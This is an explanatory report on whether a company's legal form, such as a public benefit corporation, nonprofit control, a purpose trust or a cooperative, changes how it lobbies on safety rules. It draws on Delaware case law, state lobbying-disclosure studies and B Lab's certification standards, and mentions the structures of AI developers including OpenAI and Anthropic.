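# Does a company's legal form change how it lobbies on safety rules?

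## How legal form could affect lobbying, and how to test whether it does

Companies lobby governments on safety rules, which are rules meant to protect the public. Examples include limits on power station emissions, minimum staffing in nursing homes, the capital a lender must hold against losses, and the tests an AI developer must run before it releases a model. Most companies that lobby on these rules are conventional corporations, for-profit firms with no public purpose written into their charters. A minority have a different legal form. Legal form here means both the type of organisation a firm is in law and the charter terms that fix its purpose and who controls it. Directors of a benefit corporation, for example, must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. Charities and foundations control some very large businesses, customers own cooperatives, and a trust picks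 directors at a few firms.

People who choose unusual legal forms for their companies usually hope the form will matter when profit and the public interest conflict. Lobbying on safety rules is one area where they do conflict, often with large sums at stake. The question has become more important because OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, both have unusual legal forms and lobby on laws that would regulate them. Hardly anyone has studied it directly. Most of the evidence comes from cases where firms of different forms faced the same rule, or where one firm changed its form, and these cases are easy to misread without some knowledge of the law and a little arithmetic.

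### The legal forms

Delaware law governs many of the largest US companies, so its courts have done much to define the duties of a conventional corporation's directors. Directors owe those duties to the company and its stockholders. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Kenneth T. Simeone v. The Walt Disney Company* (2023) quotes an earlier ruling that directors must "maximize the value of the corporation over the long-term" for the stockholders' benefit. Many stockholders now own shares across the whole market, so a firm that damages the rest of the economy may hurt them through their other holdings. A Meta stockholder sued the company's directors on roughly that theory and lost in April 2024. *Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors’ Fiduciary Duties* (2024), by Orrick, the law firm that defended Meta, describes directors' duties as "firm-specific". This matters for safety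 rules because most of their benefit falls outside the firms that must obey them.

The duty is looser than it sounds. Directors may raise wages, give to charity or protect a company's culture if they can rationally connect the decision to long-run stockholder value, and Delaware judges do not second-guess the connection. A court would be unlikely to stop a conventional board from backing an expensive safety rule if the board said that a disaster would drive away the company's customers or lead to a harsher law.

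A public benefit corporation (PBC), Delaware's version of the benefit corporation, is a for-profit company with stockholders. Under section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, its charter must name one or more specific public benefits, which can be almost any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people or interests other than the stockholders as such. Section 365 requires the directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter. The statute sets no weights for these, so a board that puts 98% of its concern on returns and a board that puts 40% there could both claim to be balancing.

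If a PBC lobbied against its own stated purpose, few people could sue over it. Directors owe no duty to the beneficiaries, so someone injured by the company's product cannot sue the board for neglecting the public benefit. Under section 367, stockholders can sue only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At a listed PBC worth $100 billion, $2 million is 0.002% of the stock, which a moderately rich individual might hold. At a private PBC of the same value, the plaintiffs would need to own $2 billion of stock.

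Even if plaintiffs meet that requirement, a safe harbour protects directors. A director satisfies the duty to balance if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary ...". Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance without a conflict of interest does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules that let companies shield directors from personal liability. Plaintiffs also have little information to draw on. Section 366 requires a statement to stockholders at least every two years, covering the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress and its assessment of success. The list of required contents does not mention lobbying, and the company has to publish the statement only if its charter or bylaws say so.

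Delaware's first ruling on these duties came on 29 July 2026. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, whose board had approved a financing that would lift two investors' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders complained that a committee of directors had not sought the best price. At a conventional corporation, directors selling control must get the best value reasonably available for stockholders. According to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026), the judge held that PBC directors selling control must instead balance all three sets of interests. The judge read the safe harbour's last phrase to exclude only decisions that amount to corporate waste, applied the safe harbour and dismissed the claims. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell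 Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026), a law firm's memorandum on the case, adds that directors should still keep a clear record of the interests they considered.

The ruling protected directors from stockholders who wanted more money. A board would have the same protection whether it backed a costly safety rule or fought one. The PBC form allows directors to sacrifice some profit for the public, but gives almost nobody the power to make them do it.

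The public benefit corporation (PBC) form is also easier to abandon than it used to be. Until 2020, a PBC needed the votes of two-thirds of its outstanding shares to drop its public benefit or convert to a conventional corporation. Amendments that year cut this to a majority, according to Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020), and the current section 363 no longer requires a special vote to leave the form. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status as Welcoming* (2020) describes the two-thirds rule as a deterrent to investors who worried about their exit, and notes that a company can write a higher threshold into its own charter. A legal device that makes a company's purpose hard for later owners or managers to change is called a mission lock, and without such a charter clause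 the PBC form is a weak one.

Nonprofit control goes further because it determines who chooses the directors. Eldar and Ørberg's *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2026) defines it as a nonprofit owning a for-profit subsidiary and having decisive influence over it, usually through a majority of the votes or the right to appoint the board. This structure is attractive because a nonprofit may not distribute its surplus to the people who run it, so they, unlike owners, do not get rich by neglecting the mission.

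Two different arrangements go by this name. In one, the business itself carries out the mission. The Greyston Foundation owns a bakery that employs people whom other employers turn away, and this hiring is the charitable work. In the other, the business makes money and the nonprofit gives it away. Eldar and Ørberg's examples are the foundations that control Novo Nordisk, Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex. They argue that companies of this second type maximise the value of their cash flows much as their competitors do, while other scholars describe foundation-owned firms in general as driven by purpose. If Eldar and Ørberg are right, such a company has no special reason to welcome a costly safety rule. Its owner may even be able to defend resisting one on charitable grounds, since each dollar of lost profit is a dollar less for hospitals or research.

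Some firms mix the two. At Patagonia, the clothing company, a perpetual purpose trust holds voting control and keeps production in line with environmental aims, while a separate social-welfare organisation holds 98% of the rights to the company's cash. A purpose trust exists to carry out a purpose and need not have an identifiable person as its beneficiary. Delaware has allowed perpetual purpose trusts for non-charitable purposes since 2008. A Delaware purpose trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board. In *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), an opinion piece in Bloomberg Government, Eldar and Ørberg class Anthropic as a firm whose operations serve its mission. They think OpenAI, whose parent is a charity, has moved since its 2025 restructuring towards the type whose surplus funds good works.

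Tax law has kept nonprofit control of companies rarer in the United States than in Europe. A private foundation, which typically depends on one donor or a few, faces a tax of up to 200% if it keeps more than 20% of a company's voting stock. An exception named after the food company Newman's Own lets a foundation own all of a business, but only if the business pays the foundation all its net operating income and the main donors and their families do not control both the business and the foundation. Public charities, which include hospitals, universities and organisations with many small donors, face few such restrictions. OpenAI's nonprofit is a public charity.

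The people who use a cooperative own it. Each member typically has one vote, however much they buy, and the cooperative returns its surplus to members or reinvests it. Its purpose is to serve its members, which may not always serve the public. For example, an electricity cooperative's members breathe the air near its power plants, but they also pay for any pollution controls, and the smoke may drift to people who aren't members.

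Formal control can also fail in practice. Eldar and Ørberg cite OpenAI in 2023 as a warning. Microsoft had no say in choosing the nonprofit's board, but it supplied capital and could hire away the staff, and the board gave way. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* (2025), a *Harvard Law Review* chapter, extends the worry to Anthropic. It argues that both companies limited their shareholders' power but gave other parties large stakes in future profits, and that these "superstakeholders" push the companies towards profit anyway. If so, legal form might have very little effect on lobbying, even where the charter is unchanged.

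### Who decides what a company lobbies for

In all of these kinds of company, managers, supervised by the board, normally decide whether to lobby for or against a given rule. *Corporate Political Speech* (Bebchuk and Jackson, 2010) describes directors and executives as having "virtually plenary authority" over this decision, because the law treats political speech like any other business decision. Bebchuk and Jackson object to this. Their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, also titled *Corporate Political Speech* (2010), lists a shareholder vote, a role for independent directors and detailed disclosure as safeguards that corporate law has for certain special decisions. None of these safeguards applies when a company takes a side on a bill.

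The Disney case tested how much a dissatisfied stockholder can do about that. In early 2022 Florida's legislature considered a bill to restrict teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity in early school grades. Disney at first said nothing in public. After employees and creative partners protested, the board held a special meeting, and the next day the chief executive announced the company's opposition to the bill. Florida's politicians retaliated by moving to dissolve the special district through which Disney governed the land around its resort. A stockholder then asked for internal documents, alleging that directors might have put their own beliefs ahead of the company's interests.

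He was asking only to inspect records, which requires a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, the lowest standard of proof in Delaware law, and he still lost. The judge wrote that speaking or staying silent on public policy is "an ordinary business decision", and that disagreeing with a business decision is not evidence of misconduct. The directors had deliberated, had no disabling conflicts, and could reasonably think that the workforce's goodwill was worth the political risk. The same reasoning would apply to a stockholder who objected to a chemical company fighting or supporting a safety rule. At a PBC, the statutory safe harbour gives directors further protection.

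Tax law directly limits charities' political activity. An organisation exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code may not support or oppose candidates, and lobbying may not form a substantial part of its activities. Most public charities can instead choose a numerical test for lobbying, which caps annual spending on a sliding scale up to $1 million. Private foundations face a penalty tax on most lobbying spending. None of these limits apply to a charity's for-profit subsidiary if it is a genuinely separate organisation. The subsidiary can hire as many lobbyists as it can afford, sponsor a political action committee and fund election spending, though it cannot deduct its lobbying costs from its taxable income.

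When a charity controls a company, the law restricts the charity's political activity but not the company's. This is a little perverse, since the charity is the part with the mission and the company mainly brings in the revenue. The charity's board could still tell the company to take a particular position, but the company's own people will usually run the lobbying.

### Channels of influence and the public record

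The most obvious way companies influence policy is through professional lobbyists, who talk to legislators and their staff. Bombardini and Trebbi (2025), in *The Political Power of Firms*, put federal lobbying spending above $4 billion in 2023, with around 12,000 registered lobbyists, and describe many other routes. A corporation's political action committee, or PAC, collects donations from employees and shareholders and gives limited sums to candidates. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with a candidate, and companies have been able to fund super PACs from their own treasuries since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010. Certain nonprofits can spend on politics without naming their donors. Firms also mobilise employees, run advertising campaigns, comment on draft regulations, sue agencies over final ones, and pay dues to trade associations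 that do all of this for a whole industry.

Federal lobbying reports cover a narrow part of this activity. They list the client, the lobbyist, the money, the issues, and the chamber of Congress or agency contacted. They do not have to record what the lobbyist asked for, which is the most important fact for this question. Two firms that each spent $500,000 lobbying on the same bill, one to pass it and one to kill it, could file nearly identical reports. Some influence never appears in the reports. People need not register if lobbying for a client takes up less than 20% of their working time, and Bombardini and Trebbi point out that a credible threat to fund a politician's opponent may work without anyone spending money.

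Researchers also can't use one type of political spending as a measure of another. Furnas, LaPira and Brock, in *Conflating Lobbying and PACs* (2025), matched lobbying reports to campaign-finance records from 1998 to 2018. Of 9,076 politically active organisations in 1998, 64% only lobbied, 24% only made PAC contributions, and 12% did both; ten years later the share doing both was 10%. Organisations with PACs nonetheless accounted for about three-quarters of all lobbying expenditure. A mission-driven firm's statement that it has no PAC therefore doesn't show whether, or how much, it lobbies.

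Other public records do show companies' positions. Comments on proposed federal regulations usually argue for specific changes, court filings set out which parts of a rule a company wants struck down, and a few states make lobbyists declare which side they are on. A trade association's comment, however, gives the position its members settled on, which may hide a member's dissent or let a firm take a harder line than it does in its own press releases. Companies can also fund charities that comment on rules. In research that Bombardini and Trebbi summarise, a grant from a corporate foundation made the recipient 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as the company, and their comments used similar language. A nonprofit's letter supporting a company's position is therefore weaker evidence of independent agreement than it appears.

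### A simple model of a firm's position

Suppose that a firm supports a rule when

w × B + P > 0

and opposes it when the sum is negative. B is the rule's benefit to the public as the firm's leaders judge it. P is the rule's effect on the firm's own profit. The weight w is how much the leaders care about the public benefit compared with profit, so that at w = 0.2 they would give up 20 cents of profit for a dollar of benefit to others. This is an illustration only. Nobody has measured w for any company, and the numbers below are invented.

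If a rule with B = 100 would also raise a firm's profit by 5 (P = +5), even a firm with w = 0 supports it, so support is not evidence of concern for the public. If the rule would instead cost the firm 20 (P = −20), the firm supports it only if 100w is more than 20, so w must be above 0.2. A firm with w = 0.1 gets −10 and opposes the rule, while a firm with w = 0.3 gets +10 and supports it. The table compares a firm that cares only about profit with one at w = 0.3 across five rules.

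| Rule | B | P | Firm with w = 0 | Firm with w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good for the public, profitable | 100 | +5 | +5, supports | +35, supports |
| Good for the public, costly | 100 | −20 | −20, opposes | +10, supports |
| Good for the public, very costly | 100 | −40 | −40, opposes | −10, opposes |
| Harmful in the firm's view, profitable | −40 | +5 | +5, supports | −7, opposes |
| Harmful in the firm's view, costly | −40 | −20 | −20, opposes | −32, opposes |

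The firms take different positions on only two of the five rules. In the third row, a firm that cares about the public opposes a good rule because complying would cost too much. In the fourth and fifth, it opposes a rule because its leaders sincerely believe the rule would do harm, perhaps by forcing nursing homes to close and displacing their patients, or by giving less careful competitors an advantage. Opposition to a safety rule is therefore, by itself, poor evidence that a firm has abandoned its mission.

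That conclusion gives companies an easy excuse, and the model shows why it is hard to refute. An outsider can see a company's position and sometimes estimate P, but the other term is the product of w and B, and the outsider can't tell from the position which of the two is low. If the leaders in the second row judged the benefit to be 50 instead of 100, they would need a w above 0.4 to support the rule, so the firm at 0.3 would switch sides. Leaders who stand to lose 20 have a strong incentive to persuade themselves that the benefit is small. It helps to have independent evidence about what the rule would do, and to check whether a firm's estimate of the benefit falls just as the cost to the firm rises.

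Legal form could affect lobbying in several ways. The PBC statute lets directors act openly on a w above zero, without having to present a sacrifice of profit as a way to raise long-run profit. Nonprofit control or a trust may put people with a higher w on the board. Capping investors' returns would reduce their personal stake in P. A cooperative changes whose gains and losses count in P, because its customers are its owners. All of these effects could also be close to zero, because conventional boards already have a lot of freedom and investors can put a lot of pressure on boards under the other legal forms.

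### Telling the effect of form from everything else

The natural first test is to compare the positions that firms with different legal forms take on a single rule. Because the firms all face the same text at the same time, differences in wording or timing can't explain differences in their positions. Differences in cost still can. A small nonprofit nursing home and a large for-profit chain may face quite different costs from the same staffing requirement, and if the nonprofit already employs enough nurses, its support may have nothing to do with its legal form. The comparison is therefore most useful between firms of similar size in a similar line of business.

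Even a perfect match between firms does not remove the selection effect. Founders who care about the public are more likely to choose a benefit corporation or a trust, and they would probably have lobbied in much the same way if they had run a conventional corporation. The two groups of firms would then lobby differently, but legal form would not be the cause. Research on political connections has the same problem because, as Bombardini and Trebbi note, connected firms are "highly selected". Economists in that field address it by studying events such as a politician's sudden death or a very close election, which change a firm's connections for reasons unrelated to the firm, but no comparable event determines a company's legal form.

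The nearest substitute is to follow one firm through a change of form, or through a change in the pressures on it while its form stays the same. If the same leaders in the same industry start to lobby differently after a conversion, selection at the founding cannot be the whole explanation. This second test is limited because firms usually convert for a reason. A company that gives up nonprofit control to raise capital has new investors, bigger plans and more to lose from regulation, so P changes along with w. The bills also change from year to year, and a firm that supported a mild one and later fought a strict one may have applied the same standard to both.

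The third test is whether the firm takes costly positions, those that lower its own expected profit. Supporting a rule with a negative P counts, as does opposing a rule that would have made the firm money. Bombardini and Trebbi describe a theoretical model by Lyon and Maxwell that explains why cost is informative. If a firm's payoff depends only on which policy the government adopts, and not on the facts that would make the policy wise, the firm would say the same thing whatever the facts were, so a politician learns nothing about them from its lobbying. An advocate who also cares about the facts can send a credible signal by paying to lobby.

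Whether a lobbying position is costly to a firm depends on how the rule affects its competitors as well as on the firm's own compliance costs. Suppose a rule costs a firm 10 to obey but costs its smaller competitors far more, and some of them shrink or close, so the firm gains new business worth 15. Then P = −10 + 15 = +5, and even a firm that cared only about profit would back the rule while truthfully complaining about the expense. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. It is especially likely to mislead researchers studying mission-driven firms, because a company that already tests its products carefully or pays for cleaner equipment loses little when the law makes everyone do so, while its competitors bear the cost. Such a company's support for the rule may be sincere, but a profit-maximiser in its place would support it too.

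Reputation complicates the calculation in a similar way. A public stand can please customers and staff whatever happens to the rule, as Disney's board evidently judged, and a firm that recruits people by talking about its mission has more to gain than its rivals from looking public-spirited. A firm can also earn goodwill by endorsing a bill that is certain to fail, without ever having to comply with it. A position is most informative when a firm takes it while the outcome is still open, on provisions that would bind the firm harder than its competitors, and also defends it in private and inside its trade association. Few records are good enough to show all of this.

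## Lobbying positions that firms had to declare in five US states

Five US states make companies disclose something that federal lobbying reports leave out, which is whether they want a bill to pass. In Colorado, Iowa, Nebraska, New Jersey and Wisconsin, an organisation that lobbies on a bill must record its stance as support, opposition or undecided. He, Henisz and colleagues, in *Walking the CSR Talk in Politics*, used these records to check whether large companies lobby for the environmental and social causes they talk about. (CSR is corporate social responsibility.)

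The study did not look at legal form, but a benefit corporation's charter contains a statement of purpose. If statements of concern have little connection with lobbying at ordinary companies, a charter would have to do more than state a purpose to change a firm's position. The figures may still change. The August 2025 update of He's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a retitled version, *Walking the Sustainability Talk in Politics*, which the *Strategic Management Journal* had asked the team to revise and resubmit.

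### How the study measured positions and talk

The team collected the five states' records for 2015 to 2020 and counted each client's stance on each bill once a year. If a company sent lobbyists to three meetings in 2018 to oppose the same bill, that counted as one declaration. By this count, organisations of every kind made 388,083 declarations on 33,890 bills.

Software then sorted the bills by topic, comparing phrases from each bill's summary with keywords that the company MSCI uses to rate firms on environmental and social performance. A bill went into a topic if its match with that topic outweighed its match with all the others combined. This gave 2,739 environmental bills and 17,273 social ones. The social group includes chemical safety, consumer finance and public health, where many bills are safety rules, but also schooling and internet access.

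A firm that supports a bill about wind power may be trying to help wind power or stop it, so the team also needed to know whether each bill favored or opposed renewable energy. They inferred this from the average ideology of the bill's sponsors. In Nebraska, for example, the sponsors of a 2018 bill to require certain public power districts to generate renewable electricity leaned liberal, while the sponsors of a 2017 bill proposing a moratorium on industrial wind projects leaned conservative. The team counted a firm as supporting renewable energy if it backed a bill like the 2018 one or opposed a bill like the 2017 one.

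To measure talk, the team took all the words in companies' annual reports to shareholders that matched its dictionaries of management topics, such as costs, customers and suppliers, and calculated the share that were environmental or social. This measures how much a company discusses a subject, not what it says about it. An oil company that warns investors about the cost of new pollution rules scores for environmental talk, as does a company that promises to cut its emissions.

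The measure of board oversight comes from the CPA-Zicklin Index, which the Center for Political Accountability, a nonprofit, has compiled since 2011 to rate large companies on political disclosure and accountability. He and colleagues used six yes-or-no items from it. They ask whether

- a public policy says that the board regularly oversees political activity,
- a board committee reviews the company's policy on political spending,
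- a committee reviews the spending itself,
- a committee reviews payments to trade associations and similar groups,
- a committee approves political spending,
- a committee made up only of outside directors oversees political activity.

Each yes earns a point, and the average score was about 2 out of 6. In 2020, 98 companies in the sample had a public policy of board oversight, while only 20 had a committee that approved spending. Most of the items concern money, so a board could score well even if it rarely discusses which bills the company's lobbyists are trying to block.

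The team started from 5,538 companies that had been in either of two broad US stock indexes and matched their names to the lobbying records. The full analysis covers 238 firms that had lobbied in at least one of the states and for which index data existed, with 799 yearly observations. Leaving out the controls and some terms for the board's mix of industry backgrounds, the model is

declarations = β₁ × talk + β₂ × oversight + β₃ × (talk × oversight) + firm effect + year effect

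The firm effect controls for everything about a company that stays constant, such as its industry, and the year effect controls for changes shared by all companies. The model is therefore mainly a test of whether a firm lobbies for the environment more than usual when it talks about the environment more than usual. If β₃ is positive when the outcome is support, the link between talk and support is stronger at firms with more board oversight.

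### What the study found

Added up across topics, He and colleagues' figures show that the matched firms took 290 clear positions on environmental causes and opposed the cause in 196 (68%). On social causes, they took 1,820 clear positions and opposed the cause in 1,285 (71%). Firms may lobby mainly when a bill threatens them, so these percentages don't show what firms think of environmental or social regulation in general.

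The table gives the regression results, with p-values in brackets. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if there were no real relationship. "Clear" counts leave out undecided stances, while "Total" counts include them as soft opposition to the bill.

| Declarations per firm per year | Talk (β₁) | Talk × oversight (β₃) |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental: clear support | 0.0073 (0.793) | 0.0338 (0.033) |
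| Environmental: total support | −0.0643 (0.287) | 0.0498 (0.035) |
| Environmental: clear opposition | −0.0603 (0.116) | 0.0119 (0.485) |
| Environmental: total opposition | −0.0162 (0.838) | 0.0113 (0.722) |
| Social: clear support | 0.0581 (0.272) | 0.0139 (0.626) |
| Social: total support | −0.4602 (0.023) | 0.2211 (<0.001) |
| Social: clear opposition | 0.1085 (0.419) | −0.0004 (0.991) |
| Social: total opposition | 0.3501 (0.099) | −0.1655 (0.008) |

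The paper doesn't report whether the team rescaled the talk and oversight scores before running the model, so the coefficients' signs and p-values are easier to interpret than their sizes.

Environmental talk did not predict support or opposition on either way of counting. However, a modest link would be hard to detect, because the average firm made only 0.07 clear declarations of environmental support a year, or about one every fourteen years. In comparisons between firms, environmental talk correlates about equally with clear support (0.25) and clear opposition (0.22). Probably the companies that talk most about the environment are the ones that environmental bills affect most, and they lobby in both directions.

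Companies that talked more about social causes tended to lobby less for them overall. They also tended to lobby more against them, though this link was weaker. The paper suggests that companies might be using such talk to hide lobbying against those causes. A more innocent explanation it gives for mismatches in general is that the staff who write about a company's values often work separately from the staff who lobby.

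Board oversight by itself had no significant link with the direction of lobbying (β₂, not in the table), but it seemed to affect how well talk and lobbying matched. Where oversight was stronger, more environmental talk was associated with more environmental support, and more social talk with more total support and less total opposition.

The team also tested whether having directors from many industries helps, with mixed results. Boards with more varied backgrounds were associated with more clear opposition to environmental causes (0.4659, p = 0.025) and a worse match between social talk and total support (−0.5656, p = 0.044). When these boards also had strong oversight, the match on social issues improved (0.2965, p = 0.002). The two sets of regressions include 56 coefficients on talk, oversight, board backgrounds and their combinations. Chance alone would make about three of them significant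 at the 5% level, and nine were. Some of the associations are probably real, but a single result with a p-value of 0.03 or 0.04 deserves little weight.

### Undecided stances and sponsors' ideology

Most of the interesting findings depend on what "undecided" means. About 76% of the matched firms' stances on environmental and social bills were undecided. He and colleagues treat these as soft opposition because professional lobbyists told them that firms often use the label while raising concerns about a bill or trying to delay it. They also cite a 2020 Colorado bill that would have raised fees for owners of electric cars. Tesla opposed it, while Rivian, another electric carmaker, declared itself undecided, though the bill was plainly bad for both.

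Other records give reason to doubt that neutral stances are soft opposition, though that interpretation is plausible. Hall, Basseches and colleagues (2024), in *CHORUS*, compiled declared positions from 17 state legislatures, including these five. Neutral stances made up 67% of lobbying records in Iowa and 58% in Colorado, but only 23% in New Jersey and 26% in both Nebraska and Wisconsin. Lobbyists in Iowa are unlikely to be nearly three times as prone to soft opposition as those in New Jersey, so local reporting habits probably explain much of the gap. Hall and colleagues agree that a group can hide its position behind a neutral stance, but note that other groups lobby to supply information or negotiate over wording.

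The negative result for social talk comes entirely from undecided stances. Total support is clear support plus undecided stances on conservative-sponsored bills. In a linear regression with the same firms and controls, the coefficients add up in the same way. The coefficient is −0.4602 for total support and 0.0581 for clear support, so it must be −0.5183 for undecided stances. Companies that increased their social talk recorded fewer undecided stances on conservative-sponsored bills, but no less clear support for social causes. The drop in undecided stances might be hypocrisy, or the companies might only have been monitoring different bills.

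The oversight result for social issues also depends on undecided stances. With clear stances alone, both coefficients are close to zero. On environmental issues, the better match between talk and clear support (p = 0.033) holds when undecided stances are excluded. Boards that combined strong oversight with varied industry backgrounds were also associated with lower levels of clear opposition to environmental causes (−0.1296, p = 0.037), but that result concerns opposition, not how well lobbying matched talk.

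Sponsors' ideology is also only a rough guide to what a bill does. Conservative legislators sometimes sponsor bills to clean up rivers or train workers, and the method counts a company that supports such a bill as an opponent of the cause. The study's counts suggest that this happens often. On education and training, firms clearly supported 60 bills and opposed 22. Because 40 of the 60 had conservative-leaning sponsors, the study records 62 declarations of opposition to the cause and only 20 of support. On toxic emissions and waste, firms supported three bills and opposed none, but the method still produced two declarations of opposition. Some of these bills may have weakened protections, but confirming that would require reading them.

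He and colleagues describe their results as correlations. Pressure from activist shareholders, for example, could lead a company to adopt board oversight, write more about the environment and lobby differently within a few years. The firms they studied are also large, listed and politically active, whereas many benefit corporations are small and private. When a company leaves the lobbying to its trade association, the position appears under the association's name.

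### What this implies for statements of purpose

An annual report is a weaker commitment than a charter because managers can rewrite it every year and it creates no duty to balance profit against anything else. A null result for annual reports can't show that benefit corporation charters fail. It does count against using a company's statements as evidence of how it lobbies, including the statement a PBC must regularly send its stockholders. A PBC may accurately describe the good its operations do while its lobbyists oppose a bill that would require the same of every company.

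The oversight finding is fragile, but it is a reason to look at who inside the company sees the lobbying. Any corporation can give a board committee the job of reviewing its positions, and the PBC statute does not require one. If oversight is what makes lobbying match a company's stated values, a conventional corporation with an attentive committee might lobby more consistently than a PBC whose directors never ask about it. But a company can be consistent without supporting safety rules, for example if it says little about safety and opposes every safety bill.

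### How the same records could test legal form

The declared positions would allow a much more direct test than anyone seems to have run. CHORUS holds about 13 million positions, some going back to 1997. It gives each organisation an identifier and links many organisations to data on industry and lobbying spending. The public can search it online (Institute at Brown for Environment and Society, 2024). A researcher could take lists of benefit corporations from state business registers, find those that had lobbied, and pair each with a conventional corporation of similar size in the same industry that took a position on the same bill.

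If researchers compared firms on the same bill, they would not need to guess the bill's direction from its sponsors. They would also have few enough bills to read each one and judge whether it strengthened protection and what it would cost each firm. They could not copy the five-state study's model, because a firm effect absorbs anything about a firm that stays constant, and most companies never change their legal form. Firms that converted would be especially useful, since researchers could track their positions before and after the change.

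The main obstacle to comparing benefit corporations with other firms would be sample size. In the five-state study, firms supported the environmental or social cause in about 30% of their clear positions. If the true rate for benefit corporations were 45%, a large difference, researchers would need about 160 clear positions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If 76% of stances were undecided, that would take nearly 670 declarations per group, and more in practice, because one firm's positions on several bills are not independent. Benefit corporations probably haven't lobbied that much in states that record positions.

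Hall and colleagues use a statistical model to sort organisations into blocks that tend to support and oppose the same bills, so researchers don't have to judge each bill. Researchers could check whether benefit corporations fall into the same blocks as other firms in their industry or closer to consumer and environmental groups. Colorado and Montana also record both lobbying and committee testimony, so researchers could compare a company's stance at a hearing with the one its lobbyists declared. In Colorado, 58% of lobbying positions are neutral, compared with only 7% of positions in testimony. None of this would remove the selection effect, but if matched firms lobbied alike, that would be fairly strong evidence that legal form makes little difference.

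### B Lab's rules on lobbying

Some companies accept outside rules about lobbying itself. The best-known scheme for companies with a social mission is B Corp certification. According to Debevoise's *ESG Update* (2025), the nonprofit B Lab certifies for-profit companies that voluntarily meet its standards. Certification is not a legal form, though it is easy to confuse with the benefit corporation, which gets its status from its charter and a statute. A benefit corporation need not be certified, and certification gives nobody a vote on the board.

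B Lab's new standards, published in April 2025, set requirements in each of seven areas, including government affairs. The old standards added up points, so a company could offset a poor result on one subject with a good result on another. The earlier baseline requirement for a lobbying policy applied only to multinationals above $5 billion. *B Lab's New Standards Impact Topic* (Son, 2025) defines responsible lobbying as lobbying only for legislation "that creates positive social and environmental outcomes."

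Every certified company must now publish a lobbying policy when it first certifies under the new standards ("Year 0"). According to B Lab U.S. & Canada's *Responsible Influence* (2025), the company should commit in the policy to lobby only for positive social or environmental ends, using credible data, and should explain who oversees the lobbying and how outsiders can raise concerns. Large companies must also report their positions and political contributions every year from Year 0. Companies without workers and those B Lab classes as micro, small or medium have until Year 3.

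B Lab's *How to report on your lobbying positions and political contributions* requires the annual report to give the value and recipient of each political contribution and a summary of the company's "material" lobbying positions. Large companies should also list their links with trade associations and point out where an association's position conflicts with the company's own commitments. If companies report candidly, outsiders will learn things that neither federal reports nor the five states' records contain.

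Companies still decide which positions are material, write the summaries themselves and judge whether an outcome is positive. A company that fights a safety rule can therefore argue that the rule would do more harm than good. B Lab's guide to the policy requirement, *GACA1.1*, allows a company that does no lobbying to comply by saying so publicly. B Lab's *Government Affairs & Collective Action Evidence Examples* lists mostly published policies, published reports and board minutes as acceptable evidence. These can show that a policy exists and that directors approved it, but checking whether the lobbyists followed it would require something like the state records.

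Some lobbying also counts towards meeting the standards. Companies must take part in collective action, and they can do this by promoting public policy with social or environmental benefits, for example by submitting testimony in favour of stronger labour or climate rules. The company chooses the policy, so it can choose one that costs it little. A certified company's support for a popular bill is therefore weak evidence that it has taken a position that could cost it much money.

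There is very little evidence on compliance so far. B Lab U.S. & Canada's *Responsible Lobbying for B Corps* (2025) names a few large companies that have published advocacy policies, but neither of B Lab's guides gives a compliance rate or compares a company's policy with its record on bills. A small company that certified as soon as the standards appeared would not have to disclose its positions until 2028. The Good Lobby (2025), which campaigns for responsible lobbying, calls the standards a new benchmark, but its praise is not independent because B Lab adopted the group's definition of responsible lobbying.

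## Benefit corporations and rules on what they sell

Delaware had registered 5,588 public benefit corporations (PBCs) by the end of 2024. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, put that at about 1% of the corporations formed in the state since it introduced the form in 2013. No published study appears to compare the lobbying of PBCs with that of similar conventional corporations. Researchers have looked at who invests in PBCs and what their charters contain, which helps to show whether the form binds anyone. The evidence on lobbying comes from a few well-known companies with a public mission, not all of which are PBCs.

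### Who invests in benefit corporations

Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, got a list of public benefit corporations from Delaware's Secretary of State and checked each one for outside investment between 2013 and 2019. They found that 295 companies had raised about $2.55 billion in 707 funding rounds. Ten companies raised more than half of that. The study left out Laureate Education, a publicly traded university operator that had raised several billion dollars.

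Dorff and colleagues could identify the investors in about half of the funding rounds, and they ranked them by the total size of the rounds each had joined. Nine of the top ten were conventional profit-seeking firms, including Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz. This is slight evidence against the view that the PBC form changes lobbying, because a venture fund has duties to its own investors and would not normally put money into a company that it expected to campaign against its own profits.

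The same investors put less money into each PBC. The median round was $2 million, compared with $2.9 million for the other startups they backed. The gap was small in the earliest rounds, but in later-stage rounds the median was $5 million for PBCs and $21 million for the others. Companies that sell to consumers made up a third of the PBCs and received half of the money, about $13.7 million each, compared with $6.6 million for the other PBCs. Perhaps shoppers reward a company for its legal status. Some companies may also be "purpose washing", or adopting the form for its public-relations value without changing how they operate. The investment data can't separate these explanations.

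Chen and Mezzanotti had several more years of data and a much larger comparison group. Of the PBCs formed between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% raised venture capital within three years, twice the 5.6% rate for other Delaware startups. The average PBC deal was slightly larger than the average for other companies ($20.3 million against $18.8 million), so the smaller rounds that Dorff and colleagues found may have been limited to the form's early years. A few very large deals can also shift these averages a lot.

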